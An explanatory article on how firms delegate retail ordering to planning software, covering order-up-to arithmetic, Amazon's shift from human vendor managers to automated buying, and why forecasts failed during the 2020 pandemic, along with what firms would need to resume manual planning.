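# Handing supply chain planning to algorithms, and whether firms can take it back

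## How ordering is delegated to software, and what a return would require

Supply chain planning is deciding what a firm should buy, make and move, how much and when. In a shop or a wholesaler, most of this is ordering. Someone estimates how much of each product customers will buy, compares the estimate with the stock in the building and on its way, and orders the difference plus a margin for error. A planner is a person who does this work, whatever their job title (buyer, purchasing manager, replenishment coordinator). A planning system is software that does some or all of it, such as forecasting demand, setting stock levels or placing orders.

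Firms usually hand ordering over to software gradually. A planning system may start by suggesting quantities to planners and, some years later, send suppliers orders that no planner has looked at. A firm can easily stop the program, but someone must then order the goods. Whether the firm still has people who can do that, with figures they can trust, depends on what it maintained while the software was running.

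### From forecast to delivery

Wang, Sanchez Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm aversion during disruptions*, describe an ordering system in use at a large, unnamed European online grocer. Each day, forecasting software estimates the demand for every product over the next 30 days. A second program converts the forecasts into recommended orders, which purchasing managers can change before anything goes to the supplier. The lead time between an order and its arrival at the distribution centre ranged from one to 14 days for the products in the study.

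The lead time is the reason anybody has to forecast at all, since today's order can only serve customers who come after the delivery. The grocer's software handles this with the order-up-to rule, which is widespread in industry:

order = forecast demand over the lead time + safety stock − stock on hand and on order

Stock on order means goods that the firm has ordered and not yet received; a system that ignored them would buy the same goods twice. Safety stock is extra stock that the firm holds because forecasts are sometimes wrong. Its size follows from a second formula:

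safety stock = multiplier × standard deviation of the lead-time forecast error

The forecast error is actual demand over the lead time minus the forecast, and its standard deviation measures how far off the forecasts usually are. Planning systems differ in how they update their estimate of this standard deviation. The multiplier depends on the availability the firm wants, meaning the share of days on which a product does not run out. If the firm follows the rule, the stock left at the end of the lead time equals the safety stock minus the forecast error, so the product runs out only when the error exceeds the safety stock. When errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of them fall below 1.645 standard deviations, so a 95% target calls for a multiplier of 1.645.

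Suppose a shop sells a product with a forecast of 100 units a day and a lead time of four days. The standard deviation of the forecast error over the lead time is 60 units, the target availability is 95%, and the shop has 250 units on hand and on order.

- Forecast demand over the lead time: 4 × 100 = 400 units
- Safety stock: 1.645 × 60 ≈ 99 units
- Order: 400 + 99 − 250 = 249 units

A shop that had ordered every day would have about 399 units on hand and on order and would buy about 100, one day's sales. A total of 250 is roughly what remains after a day and a half without orders. Those 250 units will last two and a half days and the new delivery takes four, so the product will run out before it arrives, even though the order is exactly right. Planners who take over from failed software a few days late face the same kind of shortage.

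The formula leaves out several complications of real ordering. Some suppliers sell only in fixed batches. A shop cannot place a negative order to return surplus stock, and a customer who finds an empty shelf usually does not wait for the next delivery. Fresh food that does not sell in time becomes waste. The best safety stock for it is therefore not a simple multiple of the standard deviation, although larger forecast errors still require more safety stock. Wang and colleagues judge ordering on availability, average stock and waste together, because a firm can always improve availability by holding more stock.

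The formula also shows where a planner can intervene. At the online grocer, the forecasts come from a separate system that users find hard to alter, and the stock records feed into audits and financial reports, so safety stock is the most convenient input to change. A purchasing manager who expects a rush on the product above can raise its safety stock from 99 to 150, which increases the order from 249 to 300. This is an override, meaning a person's change to a quantity or setting that the planning system proposed.

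### The steps of delegation

The same rule can run under very different divisions of labour. What separates them most clearly is the result when the planner does nothing.

| Step | The planning system | The planner | If the planner does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | supplies a forecast or a suggested stock level | works out the order and places it | no order goes out |
| Proposal | prepares the complete order | approves, changes or rejects it | no order goes out |
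| Default action | sends the order | overrides it if something looks wrong | the order goes out |
| Default action, overrides discouraged or removed | sends the order | watches, and needs a special reason or permission to intervene, if intervention is possible at all | the order goes out |

Delegation means letting a planning system's output take effect unless a person stops or changes it. Using a system only for advice or proposals is a step before delegation. Engineers make a similar distinction. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review of research on farm robots, uses a ten-point scale of automation. At level 4, the machine suggests a decision and the person is free to choose another. At level 6, the machine carries out its own decision unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.

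Delegation also differs from the automation of physical or clerical tasks. Blanchet, McDivitt and Meyer, in *Making autonomous supply chains real*, a report from the consultancy Accenture, reserve "automation" for machines that replace human tasks and "delegation" for machines that replace human decisions. A warehouse robot, for example, can fetch boxes but does not decide how many to buy.

*Flowr* (2026) describes a supermarket system that belongs to the proposal step. Coordinators at a distribution centre used to plan deliveries to the shops by hand, with spreadsheets and under time pressure. In *Flowr*, an AI agent (a system built on a large language model that takes a series of actions towards a goal) draws up the plan, and a person must approve it before warehouse teams receive instructions.

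Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, distinguish authority, meaning the decisions a firm permits a system to make, from autonomy, meaning how independently the system makes them. If a planner receives two thousand proposals before lunch and accepts them all, the system is in effect making the decisions, even though the firm has only permitted it to propose them. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, raise the same worry about "meaningless approvals" in their five-level scheme. At the highest level, the user can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch, and they list what happens after someone presses it as an open question. For a firm that has delegated ordering, the answer depends on its fallback, meaning the people, procedures and tools it can use when the planning system is unavailable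 or wrong.

The consultancy McKinsey makes the case for discouraging overrides in *The route to no-touch planning*. It argues that planners who see new sales figures every hour feel compelled to keep adjusting, and that well-meant adjustments add errors and bias. McKinsey describes a consumer goods company that automated more than 90% of its planning tasks, but concedes that longer-range planning and the management of supply risk still needed development. The argument depends on whether overrides make orders worse, an empirical question whose answer varies with the kind of override.

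The later steps still seem to be the exception, at least for systems that managers think of as AI. RELEX Solutions, which sells planning software, surveyed 514 supply chain leaders in January 2026 (SupplyChainBrain, *AI Moves Into Core Supply Chain Decisions*). In its report, *Supply chain AI in 2026* (2026), 54% preferred that AI recommend and people decide, and only 10% would trust AI with decisions that nobody reviews. Those are preferences, which may differ from what the same firms do. *Supply Chain Planning 2026* (Garro, Caffrey and colleagues, 2026), a Boston Consulting Group report on more than 180 planning leaders, is closer to a measure of practice. Over 70% of the companies had invested in advanced planning systems, but the report describes fully autonomous planning as an aspiration. In Accenture's 2024 survey of 1,000 executives, the median company scored 16 on an index from 0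 (fully manual) to 100 (fully autonomous).

All of these figures probably understate how much ordering firms delegate to software. An order-up-to rule can send its own orders without any recent AI, so a manager may not count it in a survey about AI. RELEX suspects that some of the 15% who plan no AI already use it without knowing. The surveys are more useful on the pace of change. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, found that only 17% of 140 senior supply chain leaders were pursuing an immediate redesign of their processes around AI. RELEX calls the arrangement in which people decide "the natural middle step" on the way to automation. RELEX sells software and so has an interest in this view, but its customers may well follow that path. If firms do move in small steps, they may lose the ability to plan by hand without anyone ever deciding to give it up.

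### What a return needs

Ordering returns to people when they decide what to buy, even if they use a spreadsheet to work out the order. A retailer that switches to a newer planning system, or goes back to an older one, may escape a bad product or contract, but its ordering remains delegated if the replacement also acts by default. Such a switch provides little evidence about whether staff could do the job.

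Garro and colleagues report that after companies install advanced planning systems, only a fraction of the intended users work in them consistently, while many others go back to spreadsheets or older tools. The consultants rightly count this as a poor return on investment, but it also means that some firms have accidentally kept a fallback.

A firm that wants to keep a way to order without the software needs enough people with the skill to do it, written and rehearsed procedures, usable data, and suppliers who can take orders another way.

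A planner working without the system needs more than arithmetic. They have to forecast from past sales, know which suppliers deliver late, and notice when the rule gives a bad answer because last week's sales included a promotion. People lose skills they stop using, and new staff never acquire them if software does all the routine work. Gartner's *Preparing Supply Chain Planners for the AI-Enabled Future* (2026) attributes 70% of learning to hands-on experience and only 10% to formal training. Such round figures deserve some suspicion, but if they are even roughly right, a course cannot make up for years of missing practice. Gartner advises planning leaders to work out which capabilities they must preserve.

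To take ordering back from software, a firm needs enough planners as much as it needs skilled ones. Suppose that a firm orders 10,000 products a day and that a good planner needs one minute for each. The work would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. A firm that had kept three planners to handle exceptions could not cover its range, however good they were. It would have to order less often, drop products or repeat last week's quantities. In a survey of 509 supply chain leaders that Gartner (2026) published in February, 55% expected AI agents to reduce the need for entry-level hires, and 51% expected overall cuts in the workforce. These are managers' forecasts, and 86% of respondents agreed that firms will need new ways to develop talent. Still, most experienced planners learned the work in entry-level jobs.

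Fallback procedures have to remain usable during the failure they are meant for. In October 2025, after cyberattacks on Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Jaguar Land Rover, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged firms to keep contingency plans on paper and to plan how they would operate without their networks, as Digital Watch reported in *UK government urges firms to keep paper backups for cyberattack recovery*. An untested plan may leave out a password or phone number that the work depends on. The law firm DLA Piper (2025), summarising the agency's annual review and a letter from ministers to business leaders, advises firms to test their plans and to make their suppliers plan and test too.

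Usable data means sales history, lead times and a believable count of stock. Every term in the order-up-to rule needs one of these. In the worked example, if a record shows a lead time of six days instead of four, the order rises from 249 to 449, even if the safety stock stays the same. A planner who copies the wrong figure into a spreadsheet makes the same mistake as the software. Garro and colleagues describe a medical technology company whose planning system held lead times and capacity limits that did not match its operations. The system overstated how much the company needed to make, and planners had to rely on overrides. Corrections to the data and the planning process cut the demand figure by about $100 million within months. A cyberattack makes the problem worse, because the stock records may disappear along with the software and staff may have to count what is on the shelves.

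The last requirement depends partly on suppliers, who must be able to receive the firm's orders. Many take orders through the very kind of electronic link that fails. When a ransomware attack on 29 September 2025 disabled the system that the Japanese brewer Asahi used to handle customers' orders and shipments, its staff took orders in person, by phone and by fax, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The attack did not directly affect the production systems, according to Drinks Intel, but many breweries stopped anyway because Asahi could not process or ship orders.

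### When a return is practically impossible

Delegating planning to software is practically irreversible when a firm could undo it only at a cost or delay that it could not bear or would never choose. The definition depends on cost and delay because almost any firm could rebuild manual planning if it had unlimited time and money. Four measures make the definition usable.

- Time to resume: how long the firm takes to get orders moving again without the planning system, and how long it then takes to reach normal volume. The delay matters relative to stock. A grocer with two days of fresh food has far less time than a parts dealer with two months of bolts.
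- Cost: lost sales, waste and extra staff during the return, plus whatever the firm spends in quiet years to keep people trained and procedures current.
- Quality of manual work: availability, stock and waste under human planning, compared with what the planning system achieved on a similar range of products.
- Willingness to stay manual: whether the firm, once people are doing the work again, would keep it that way or is only waiting for the software to come back.

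Asahi is an imperfect test because its staff were replacing a system for handling customers' orders, not a planning system, but it shows why one measure is not enough. Asahi began processing orders manually on 1 October, two days after the attack, according to Drinks Intel, yet its sales still fell. *Asahi Breweries Sales Down 10 Pct after Cyberattack* (Jiji Press, 2025) reports that October sales fell from a year earlier by nearly 10% at the brewing company and by roughly 40% at the group's soft drinks company. Both figures include the effect of halted production, so manual ordering does not account for all of the loss. Jiji Press attributes the difference to the early return of one flagship beer, Super Dry, while the soft drinks company had several major products to restore. Manual ordering probably works best when a firm can concentrate on a few products in large volumes, which a supermarket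 cannot do.

Asahi took orders by hand only as an emergency measure, so there was little doubt that it wanted to return to software. Time, cost and quality are tests of whether a firm can go back to using people. A firm can pass all three and still return to the software at the first opportunity because the software is cheaper or better at the job. The firm is then delegating by choice, but it can change its mind only as long as it keeps paying for the fallback.

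## Amazon's retail buying: from advice to default

Amazon's retail business buys goods from brands and resells them. At the start of the 2010s, its staff decided most of those purchases. By the middle of the decade, software was placing the orders, and staff needed a reason to intervene.

Much of what outsiders know about the change comes from former employees. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz interviewed several for his book *Always Day One*, and TheWrap published part of it as *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*. A June 2018 Bloomberg report, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*, relies on mostly unnamed current and former staff. Amazon's managers and scientists have given their version on the company's research site. The accounts agree on the main events, but they are not fully independent. Elaine Kwon, a former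 buyer, and Neil Ackerman, a former general manager, appear in both the book and the Bloomberg report, and Amazon promotes Kantrowitz's account on its website.

### Buying by hand

Amazon called its buyers vendor managers. A vendor manager for Tide detergent, for example, decided how much each warehouse should hold and when it should arrive, negotiated the price and placed the order. Amazon hired graduates of leading schools for the job, and people from traditional retailers who already knew the suppliers. The Los Angeles Times reports that teams at annual sales meetings could see how their category's growth compared with that of Amazon's marketplace, where independent sellers offer their own goods. Sales growth was therefore at least one measure of their performance.

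In 2011 Amazon's revenue reached nearly $48 billion, and senior managers thought that staff with spreadsheets could not keep up much longer. Deepak Bhatia joined that year and later ran Supply Chain Optimization Technologies (SCOT), the team behind the buying software. In Amazon Science's *Solving some of the largest, most complex operations problems*, Bhatia argues that the groups managing stock already had only an "illusion of control". Bhatia has an obvious interest in that view, but if it is right, Amazon had outgrown manual buying before it automated and has no well-run manual system to go back to.

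### From predictions to default orders

Bhatia's team began with several months of randomised trials on media products. Algorithms managed some products and staff managed the rest as usual. Staff could override the algorithms but seldom did. Amazon then extended the approach to other categories, including groceries. Around 2014 it decided to make these categories fully automatic, although someone at the meeting predicted that "all hell will break loose". Bhatia reports that availability improved and costs fell, but gives no figures.

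According to Kantrowitz, senior managers began to ask in 2012 whether people needed to forecast, price and order at all. Employees called the initiative Project Yoda, joking that the Force from Star Wars would now do the buying. Ralf Herbrich, who arrived that November as director of machine learning, found that textbook methods worked on perhaps 100 or 1,000 products out of 20 million, but failed on products that customers bought only occasionally. His team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with those of Amazon's staff.

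Once the predictions were good enough, Amazon added them to vendor managers' tools. A vendor manager saw a suggested number of units for each region but still chose how many to order. This was advice, in the terms of the table above. Buyers still practiced ordering, since a buyer who disagreed with the software could order a different quantity and later find out whether that had been the better choice.

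In 2015 Project Yoda became Hands off the Wheel, under which vendor managers let the software place orders by itself. The dates in the two accounts differ by about a year, probably because Amazon fully automated a few categories before it applied the policy to the whole retail business. Amazon uses the name too. In 2022 Bhatia and a colleague gave a talk on "Hands-off-the-wheel automation", according to Amazon Science's *reMARS revisited*.

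### Targets for leaving orders alone

At first a vendor manager could easily change an order. If a brand gave notice of a marketing campaign, the manager could buy more, since the software could not account for the campaign. As the software improved, Amazon discouraged such changes, and anyone who made one had to justify it, according to the Los Angeles Times. Some changes needed approval from a category manager, a role Kantrowitz likens to a chief executive in TheWrap. Amazon's senior team also set high goals for the percentage of retail employees' actions that should be entirely "hands off the wheel".

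Those goals changed what counted as good work. A buyer's job had been to have the right stock, and success showed up in sales. Under a target for untouched actions, every intervention counts against the buyer, even if it helps. Suppose a vendor manager looks after 10,000 products, each with one order a week, and the target is 98% untouched. The manager can then change 200 orders a week. If a supplier's factory closes and 600 orders need changing, the manager must either miss the target or leave 400 bad orders in place. Leaving a bad order alone also takes less effort, because only changes have to be explained.

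Targets also make the override rate unreliable as evidence of how well the algorithms work. Staff in the early trials were free to intervene and rarely did, which suggests that the algorithms were ordering sensibly. Once managers press staff not to intervene, a low rate may reflect only that pressure.

Amazon may still have been right to discourage overrides, which can make orders worse. Kwon regretted the loss of freedom but told Bloomberg that the software was "a better model". But the policy was bound to give managers less practice at deciding what to order. Kwon used to spend much of the time before a big holiday thinking about this, until management took the task away. Kwon was a vendor manager only from 2014 to 2016, so the job changed quickly.

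Negotiation also moved to software. From about 2016, a brand that wanted a place in Amazon's short "lightning deals" logged in to a portal, where software decided whether to accept the offer and how many units Amazon would buy. Suppliers had to change their habits too, which matters for any return to human buyers, because a buyer needs someone at the brand to call. Some of that contact survives. The head of Amazon's stores business mentioned category managers talking to vendors when describing preparations for the tenth Prime Day, the company's annual sale, in 2024.

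### Where the buyers went

At a meeting about the Hands off the Wheel goals, an employee whom Kantrowitz calls Tim asked whether the staff should look for other work. People laughed, but the presenter eventually conceded that human involvement would fall.

Amazon mostly moved people to other jobs. In a second excerpt in TheWrap, Kantrowitz reports that many former vendor managers became product managers and program managers, who develop new products and projects inside the company. Others went to work for brands, the Los Angeles Times reports, and Kwon founded a firm that helps brands sell online. Tim knew of categories that had shrunk from 12 people to three in two years. Amazon had a reason besides software to shrink the retail team. In 2015 the marketplace overtook the retail team in the value of goods sold, with far fewer employees and twice the operating margin.

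One anonymous former employee is weak evidence for headcount across a company. But Amazon and its former staff agree on the direction of the change, since the company said it wanted to free people to build new things.

Redeploying buyers preserves more of a fallback than laying them off, because the firm can ask those who became product managers to help in an emergency. They would be rusty, since anyone who moved in 2018 has been away from buying for eight years, but the bigger obstacle is that there would be too few of them. Herbrich told Kantrowitz that a vendor manager could once handle a few hundred products and now works with 10,000 to 100,000, though an Amazon spokesperson described these figures as only an example. A range of 20 million products would need 400 vendor managers if each handled 50,000, but 40,000 if each handled 500.

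No reserve of former buyers could fill that gap, so a return to human buying would have to start with a much smaller range of products. Amazon might manage that better than most retailers, because by 2022 about 60% of sales in its store came through a service that stores and ships goods for independent sellers, who decide what to stock. This is conjecture, since no source shows Amazon trying to return to human buying. The case is therefore evidence that Amazon delegated buying to algorithms, but not that it tried to reverse this and failed.

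### White socks

The vendor managers who stayed were now "more auditors than doers", Kantrowitz writes in TheWrap. For example, Amazon's system was once missing predictions for some basic fashion products. Herbrich could not believe that white socks were hard to forecast and ordered a review of the input data. It revealed 58,000 colour categories, many of them caused by misspellings and variant spellings. After Amazon standardised the colours, the forecasts returned to normal.

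This probably happened because inconsistent labels hid similarities between products. Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's forecasting algorithm* describes a model that learned from many categories at once, because similar products sell in similar ways. If some white socks are labelled "white" and others "wht" or "whtie", software that uses colour to find similar products may not group them, and each spelling has only a short sales history.

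To fix this, someone had to know enough about retail to see that a missing sock forecast was absurd, and someone had to know the software well enough to check the colour field. Herbrich describes the shift as one from producing the outputs, such as how many units to buy, to changing the inputs. A person who changes inputs for five years becomes good at finding bad data, a skill the firm would badly need if it went back to spreadsheets, but gets little practice at choosing quantities or judging a supplier's promises. Here, the head of machine learning reported the problem, not a vendor manager.

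Later models relied even less on experts' knowledge of products. Amazon's forecasters used to send unusual products to specialised models, which meant writing that knowledge into the software. In a 2018 paper, the team described a neural network that learned the patterns from raw data and outperformed a dozen older systems. The forecasting team meanwhile grew from ten people, none of them scientists, to nearly 200. Amazon has plenty of people who understand forecasting, but their practice is in building models.

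Even the specialists find individual decisions hard to explain. In 2022, one of SCOT's vice presidents told Amazon Science that it had hundreds of people answering questions from sellers and others, such as why a product's availability had changed. The answers required hundreds of person-hours of manual investigation. A buyer who took over in an emergency would have no quick way to tell a strange but sensible order from a mistake.

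### Replacing one system with another

Amazon once concluded that its automated planning was inadequate and responded by building new software. The first automated system, which had taken three years to deploy, suited a network in which any warehouse could ship to any customer within two days. According to Amazon Science's *The evolution of Amazon's inventory planning system*, by 2016 faster delivery promises required stock close to customers, in a network where some warehouses supplied others. SCOT designed a replacement that plans stock for all these layers together.

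The team tested the system in live operations three times between 2018 and 2020. The first trial cut costs. Yan Xia, one of the scientists, said of the second that "most things didn't work as expected". The team fixed the faults, ran a third trial and put the system into service in 2020. Nobody in Amazon's account suggests that people should have taken over the buying when the second trial went badly.

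The migration took four years, partly because the buying software depended on older systems in ways the team discovered only as it went along. Handing buying decisions back to people would probably not be quick either, although in an emergency a firm would accept a much cruder replacement.

### What people and software did in spring 2020

The pandemic tested Amazon's buying systems in the same year the new one went live. Toilet paper sales rose by 213% at the peak, according to *How Amazon Is Reinventing Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2022), a promotional article. In the article, Jenny Freshwater, a former head of forecasting at Amazon, says that nobody could have anticipated the spike but that the models "reacted quickly to the new demand trend".

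Even if that is true, the shelves could still have been empty. When a forecast takes a week to correct itself, the larger order goes out a week late, and the goods then take the full lead time to arrive, if the factory has them in stock. In May, Fortune's *The challenge of plumbing the toilet paper pipeline* (2020) reported that Amazon was struggling to keep toilet paper in stock and that its skill at holding only what customers need had become a weakness. Amazon's accounts of the period don't include availability figures that would show how well the models did.

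Managers intervened on a large scale in March 2020. Publishers Weekly's *Amazon Deprioritizes Book Sales Amid Coronavirus Crisis* reported that Amazon had written to its suppliers that it had paused orders for everything except household staples, medical supplies and other products in high demand. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Amazon Prioritizes Getting Shipments Related to COVID-19 into Fulfillment Centers* (2020) dates the notice to 17 March and confirms that it also covered independent sellers. Cleveland Research's *Amazon Food and Consumables Sales Surging* (2020) reported a survey of 68 vendors, dated 18 March, in which more than 60% of those selling non-essential goods had seen a dramatic drop in orders that week.

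Ten days after the notice, Amazon began accepting additional products from sellers "item-by-item", according to The Markup's *Amazon's Shifting Definition of What Is Essential* (2020). It also tried to limit demand by cancelling Mother's Day and Father's Day discounts, postponing Prime Day and spending less on Google advertising, according to Retail Brew's *Amazon Removed Purchase Nudges to Mitigate COVID-19 Demand, WSJ Reports* (2020).

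The pause on orders was an override, but it applied to whole categories, while a vendor manager's override changed one product. Customers still wanted books, so an order-up-to rule would have kept buying them. Managers stopped those orders because Amazon needed the capacity to restock urgent goods, which the simple rule doesn't take into account. A handful of people with a list of categories can make such a decision. Choosing how many packs of nappies to send to each warehouse takes far more people, and nothing in Amazon's accounts suggests that vendor managers went back to doing it.

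Over the next two years Amazon wrote similar priorities into its software. Amazon Science's *How peak events like Prime Day helped Amazon navigate the pandemic* describes a tool for deciding what to stock when warehouse space is short. Before 2020 scientists used it for perhaps two countries and eight weeks a year, mainly ahead of Black Friday. During the pandemic they ran it all year for about a dozen countries, and sped it up by simulating samples of less than 5% of the stock. They also changed the inventory software to favour goods that customers need quickly, such as baby food, over those that can wait, such as a camera lens, which was much the same distinction managers had drawn by letter in March 2020.

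Amazon's leaders do not seem to have regarded manual planning as an alternative. In February 2021 Alicia Boler Davis, then head of the company's warehouse operations, said she could not imagine going through the pandemic without AI and machine learning, because so many variables were changing at once (Northwestern Engineering, *How Amazon Moved Faster Than Ever During the Pandemic*, 2021). She was praising her own company's technology, but the remark is a fair indication that management would not have been willing to switch it off.

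### The buying systems in 2025 and 2026

Amazon now forecasts demand for more than 400 million products each day. SCOT distributes tens of millions of products a week across the warehouse network, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. An Amazon job advertisement online in March 2025 describes systems that "automatically procure and source" goods from suppliers. People can still intervene. Freshwater said in 2022 that staff override a forecast when they know something the models could not, which would include a brand's marketing campaign.

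Meanwhile, Amazon's researchers have worked on software that learns how to order instead of following a fixed formula such as the order-up-to rule. In *Deep Inventory Management*, Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) use reinforcement learning, in which software tries out ways of ordering and adjusts itself to raise a score. They built a simulator from historical data and made it differentiable, so the software can calculate how a small change in any of its settings would alter the score, then adjust the settings to raise it. The learned policy beat simpler ordering rules in simulations and in real use.

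*Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) reports three trials of such policies at "a large e-retailer", probably Amazon, since the method has the same name. The trials lasted several months and compared the learned policies with the order-up-to type of rule already in use, across thousands of products. In the first trial, stock fell by 15.2% without a clear change in the score. In the other two, which tested a different version, the score rose by 3.5% and 2.7%, while stock rose by 11.1% and 3.3%. The gains are modest, though a few per cent is a lot of money at this scale. Thousands of products are a small part of Amazon's range, so the trials do not show that learned policies place most of its orders today. Alibaba has gone further than these trials, with a learned policy that managed replenishment for every product on its consumer platform by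 October 2025, according to *DeepStock* (2026).

A learned policy can make human intervention harder. The planner in the worked example above prepared for a rush by raising the safety stock. If software goes straight from the data to an order, there may be no safety stock figure to raise. The planner can still change the order, but without seeing how much of it is a margin for error. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this by building known features of good ordering rules into the policy, to improve its performance and make it easier to interpret.

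Amazon also sells its planning methods to other firms. AWS offers "AI teammates" that recommend decisions, explain their reasoning and learn from what a customer's planning team does. A firm can start by treating the recommendations as advice, as Amazon's vendor managers did before 2015.

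## What went wrong in automated ordering in 2020 and 2021

Amazon and many other firms ran short of toilet paper in spring 2020. Planning systems at most retailers work from the same inputs (past sales, stock records and lead times), and the pandemic made all three unreliable within weeks. The arithmetic of the order-up-to rule was still sound, but with unreliable inputs it produced bad orders.

### Why past sales stopped working

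Forecasting software usually projects past sales forward. *The algorithms big companies use to manage their supply chains don’t work*, published by The Verge in April 2020, gives the example of a shop that stocks more lawnmowers this April because it sold a lot of them last April. This works as long as customers behave roughly as they did before. In March 2020, some customers bought months' worth of goods in a day, according to *Digesting the shocks*, an article by Ralf Seifert and Richard Markoff for the Swiss business school IMD.

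Seifert and Markoff point out that toilet paper had been the usual example of a perfectly forecastable product. This predictability made things worse, because the safety stock formula sets a small margin when past forecast errors are small. The products that had been easiest to forecast therefore had the least protection.

Some of the extra demand lasted. In a Knowledge at Wharton article, an academic named Fisher says he was told that people used 40% of toilet paper outside the home before the pandemic. If all of that use had moved into homes, household use would have risen by two thirds, from 60 of every 100 rolls to all 100. His colleague Veeraraghavan thinks hoarding is generally the wrong explanation. Stocking up probably caused the first spike, and office closures probably caused the higher sales that followed. Sales records show only the total, so a planner has to know about the closures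 to separate the two.

### Demand that the tills did not record

Once shelves were empty, sales records understated what customers wanted, because tills record only what people buy. Suppose a shop normally sells 100 units of a product a day and receives 100 each morning. It starts Monday with 200 units, including that day's delivery. From Tuesday, customers want 250 a day. Orders take four days to arrive, so every delivery up to and including Friday's was ordered before the rush.

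| Day | Customers want | Units available | Recorded sales | Unrecorded demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 250 | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| Wednesday | 250 | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Thursday | 250 | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Friday | 250 | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Total | 1,100 | | 600 | 500 |

Recorded sales look most normal on the days when the shortage is worst. From Wednesday to Friday the shop records sales of exactly 100 a day, its usual figure, while it turns away demand for another 150. Software that forecasts from the last three days would order 100 a day, and the shelf would be just as empty the following week. If deliveries stopped, recorded sales would fall to zero, and so would the forecast.

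A planner who knows when a product sold out can better estimate how many units customers wanted. If a shop sells the last of 100 units at an hour by which it has usually made 40% of its daily sales, demand for the full day was about 250 units. Software can make the same correction if it has an accurate record of when the stock ran out. Sales can also overstate demand. If customers who cannot find one brand of pasta buy another instead, the second brand's sales will exceed the usual demand for it.

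### Temporary demand and late deliveries

After the shelves filled up again, the danger was ordering too much. Many replenishment systems use simple moving averages, according to IMD. Suppose a shop sells 700 units a week for three weeks, then 2,100 in the fourth as customers stock up. The four-week average rises to 1,050 a week, 50% above normal. Even if sales return to 700 immediately, the average stays at 1,050 for four weeks, until the week of 2,100 drops out of the calculation. Actual sales may well fall below 700 during those weeks, since people with full cupboards have no reason to buy.

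Joel Beal, a co-founder of the analytics company Alloy, described a real case to The Verge. A large retailer's sales of one product rose by 40% in March, and it placed a huge order for April. The manufacturer knew that demand had already crashed and told the retailer to buy less, which it did. Beal could not name either company, and he is an interested party because Alloy sells analysis to consumer goods firms, but the anecdote is plausible. The two firms solved the problem by talking to each other, which requires people at both who know the product.

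Lead times also changed. RetailWire's *Will old-time retailing skills fix the supply chain mess created by COVID-19?* (2020), a trade article with comments from consultants and software vendors, warned that modern ordering systems would fail when delivery intervals became erratic. If the supplier in the first worked example takes eight days instead of four, forecast demand over the lead time doubles to 800 units, and forecast errors accumulate over more days. If each day's error is independent of the others, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the lead time, from 60 to about 85, and safety stock rises from 99 to 140.

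- Order with the correct lead time: 800 + 140 − 250 = 690 units
- Order with the old lead time still in the records: 249 units

The shop runs out of stock when it relies on the old figure. When somebody corrects the record, the order rises by 441 units, even though customer demand has not changed.

### The bullwhip effect

A supplier who receives that larger order cannot tell it from a surge in demand. This is one cause of the bullwhip effect, in which swings in demand grow as they pass from shops to wholesalers to factories. The effect occurs even if every firm applies the order-up-to rule correctly. Suppose a shop and its wholesaler both have a lead time of four days, keep their safety stock constant and forecast that each day's demand will be the same as the previous day's.

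1. Customers buy 120 units instead of the usual 100. The shop orders 120 to replace them and another 4 × 20 = 80 to cover its higher forecast, 200 in all.
2. The wholesaler's orders have doubled. It orders 200 units to replace what it ships and another 4 × 100 = 400 for its own higher forecast, 600 in all.
3. The next day customers buy 120 again, and the shop orders 120. The wholesaler's forecast drops from 200 to 120, so it needs 4 × 80 = 320 fewer units than it has on hand and on order. That is more than the 120 it ships, and it orders nothing.

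Sales rose 20%, and the factory received six times its normal order one day and none the next. Real systems average over weeks, which makes the swings much smaller but does not remove them. The rule works the same way in a slump. If customers buy 80 units instead of 100, the shop needs 80 units to replace what it sold but 80 fewer in stock to cover its forecast, so it orders nothing.

In spring 2020, Seifert and Markoff saw reasons to think the bullwhip effect would not occur, mainly that everyone in the supply chain knew why sales were rising. They worried more about "shortage gaming", in which customers inflate their orders to get a larger share of the goods a supplier is rationing. Knowing why sales are rising helps a planner, but a supplier's software usually receives only the order quantities.

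People who knew about the bullwhip effect could also overreact to it. Paula Rosenblum, a commenter on RetailWire, thought that grocers had been "blinded by science" and were out of everyday staples mostly because they feared the effect and had ordered too little.

### What retailers did in spring 2020

Walmart's staff kept using their planning software but checked its recommended orders more often, according to an unnamed supply chain manager who spoke to The Verge. He said the recommendations were also changing more often. The system he described recommends quantities, so people at Walmart were still involved in at least some of the ordering when the crisis began.

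Elsewhere planners intervened heavily. IMD describes them scrambling to redirect stock, decide priorities and override the quantities that systems proposed. Seifert and Markoff expected these interventions to continue, because somebody would have to correct the moving averages by hand. They also call the models that send goods from distribution centres to shops "notoriously manual", so some of this work had never been automated. Their account fits the others, but they name no grocer and don't say how many orders people changed.

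*Our Weird Behavior During the Pandemic is Messing with AI Models* (Heaven, 2020), an article in MIT Technology Review, covers the same weeks. It describes a company supplying sauces and condiments to Indian retailers that needed outside help after bulk orders broke the forecasts in its automated inventory system. The example came from a vice president of Pactera Edge, an AI consultancy that was advising several companies with such problems and said that "automation is in tailspin". Other people told Heaven that their systems were just about holding up, with manual corrections when necessary. The accounts may differ because a consultancy mostly hears from firms whose systems have broken.

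Several academics recommended changing the software's inputs instead of abandoning it. Anna Nagurney of the University of Massachusetts told The Verge that the models were still usable with different data, and she expected large retailers to build more uncertainty into them. Under the order-up-to rule, that means more safety stock. Beal expected firms to forecast next week from last week and give less weight to earlier years. David Simchi-Levi of MIT was helping a company combine its forecasts with models of the outbreak. These fixes require people who understand both the software and the shops, and they did not end the problem quickly. In September, as grocers prepared for another wave of panic buying, Marketplace (2020) reported that academics still doubted that ordering models could predict what customers would do.

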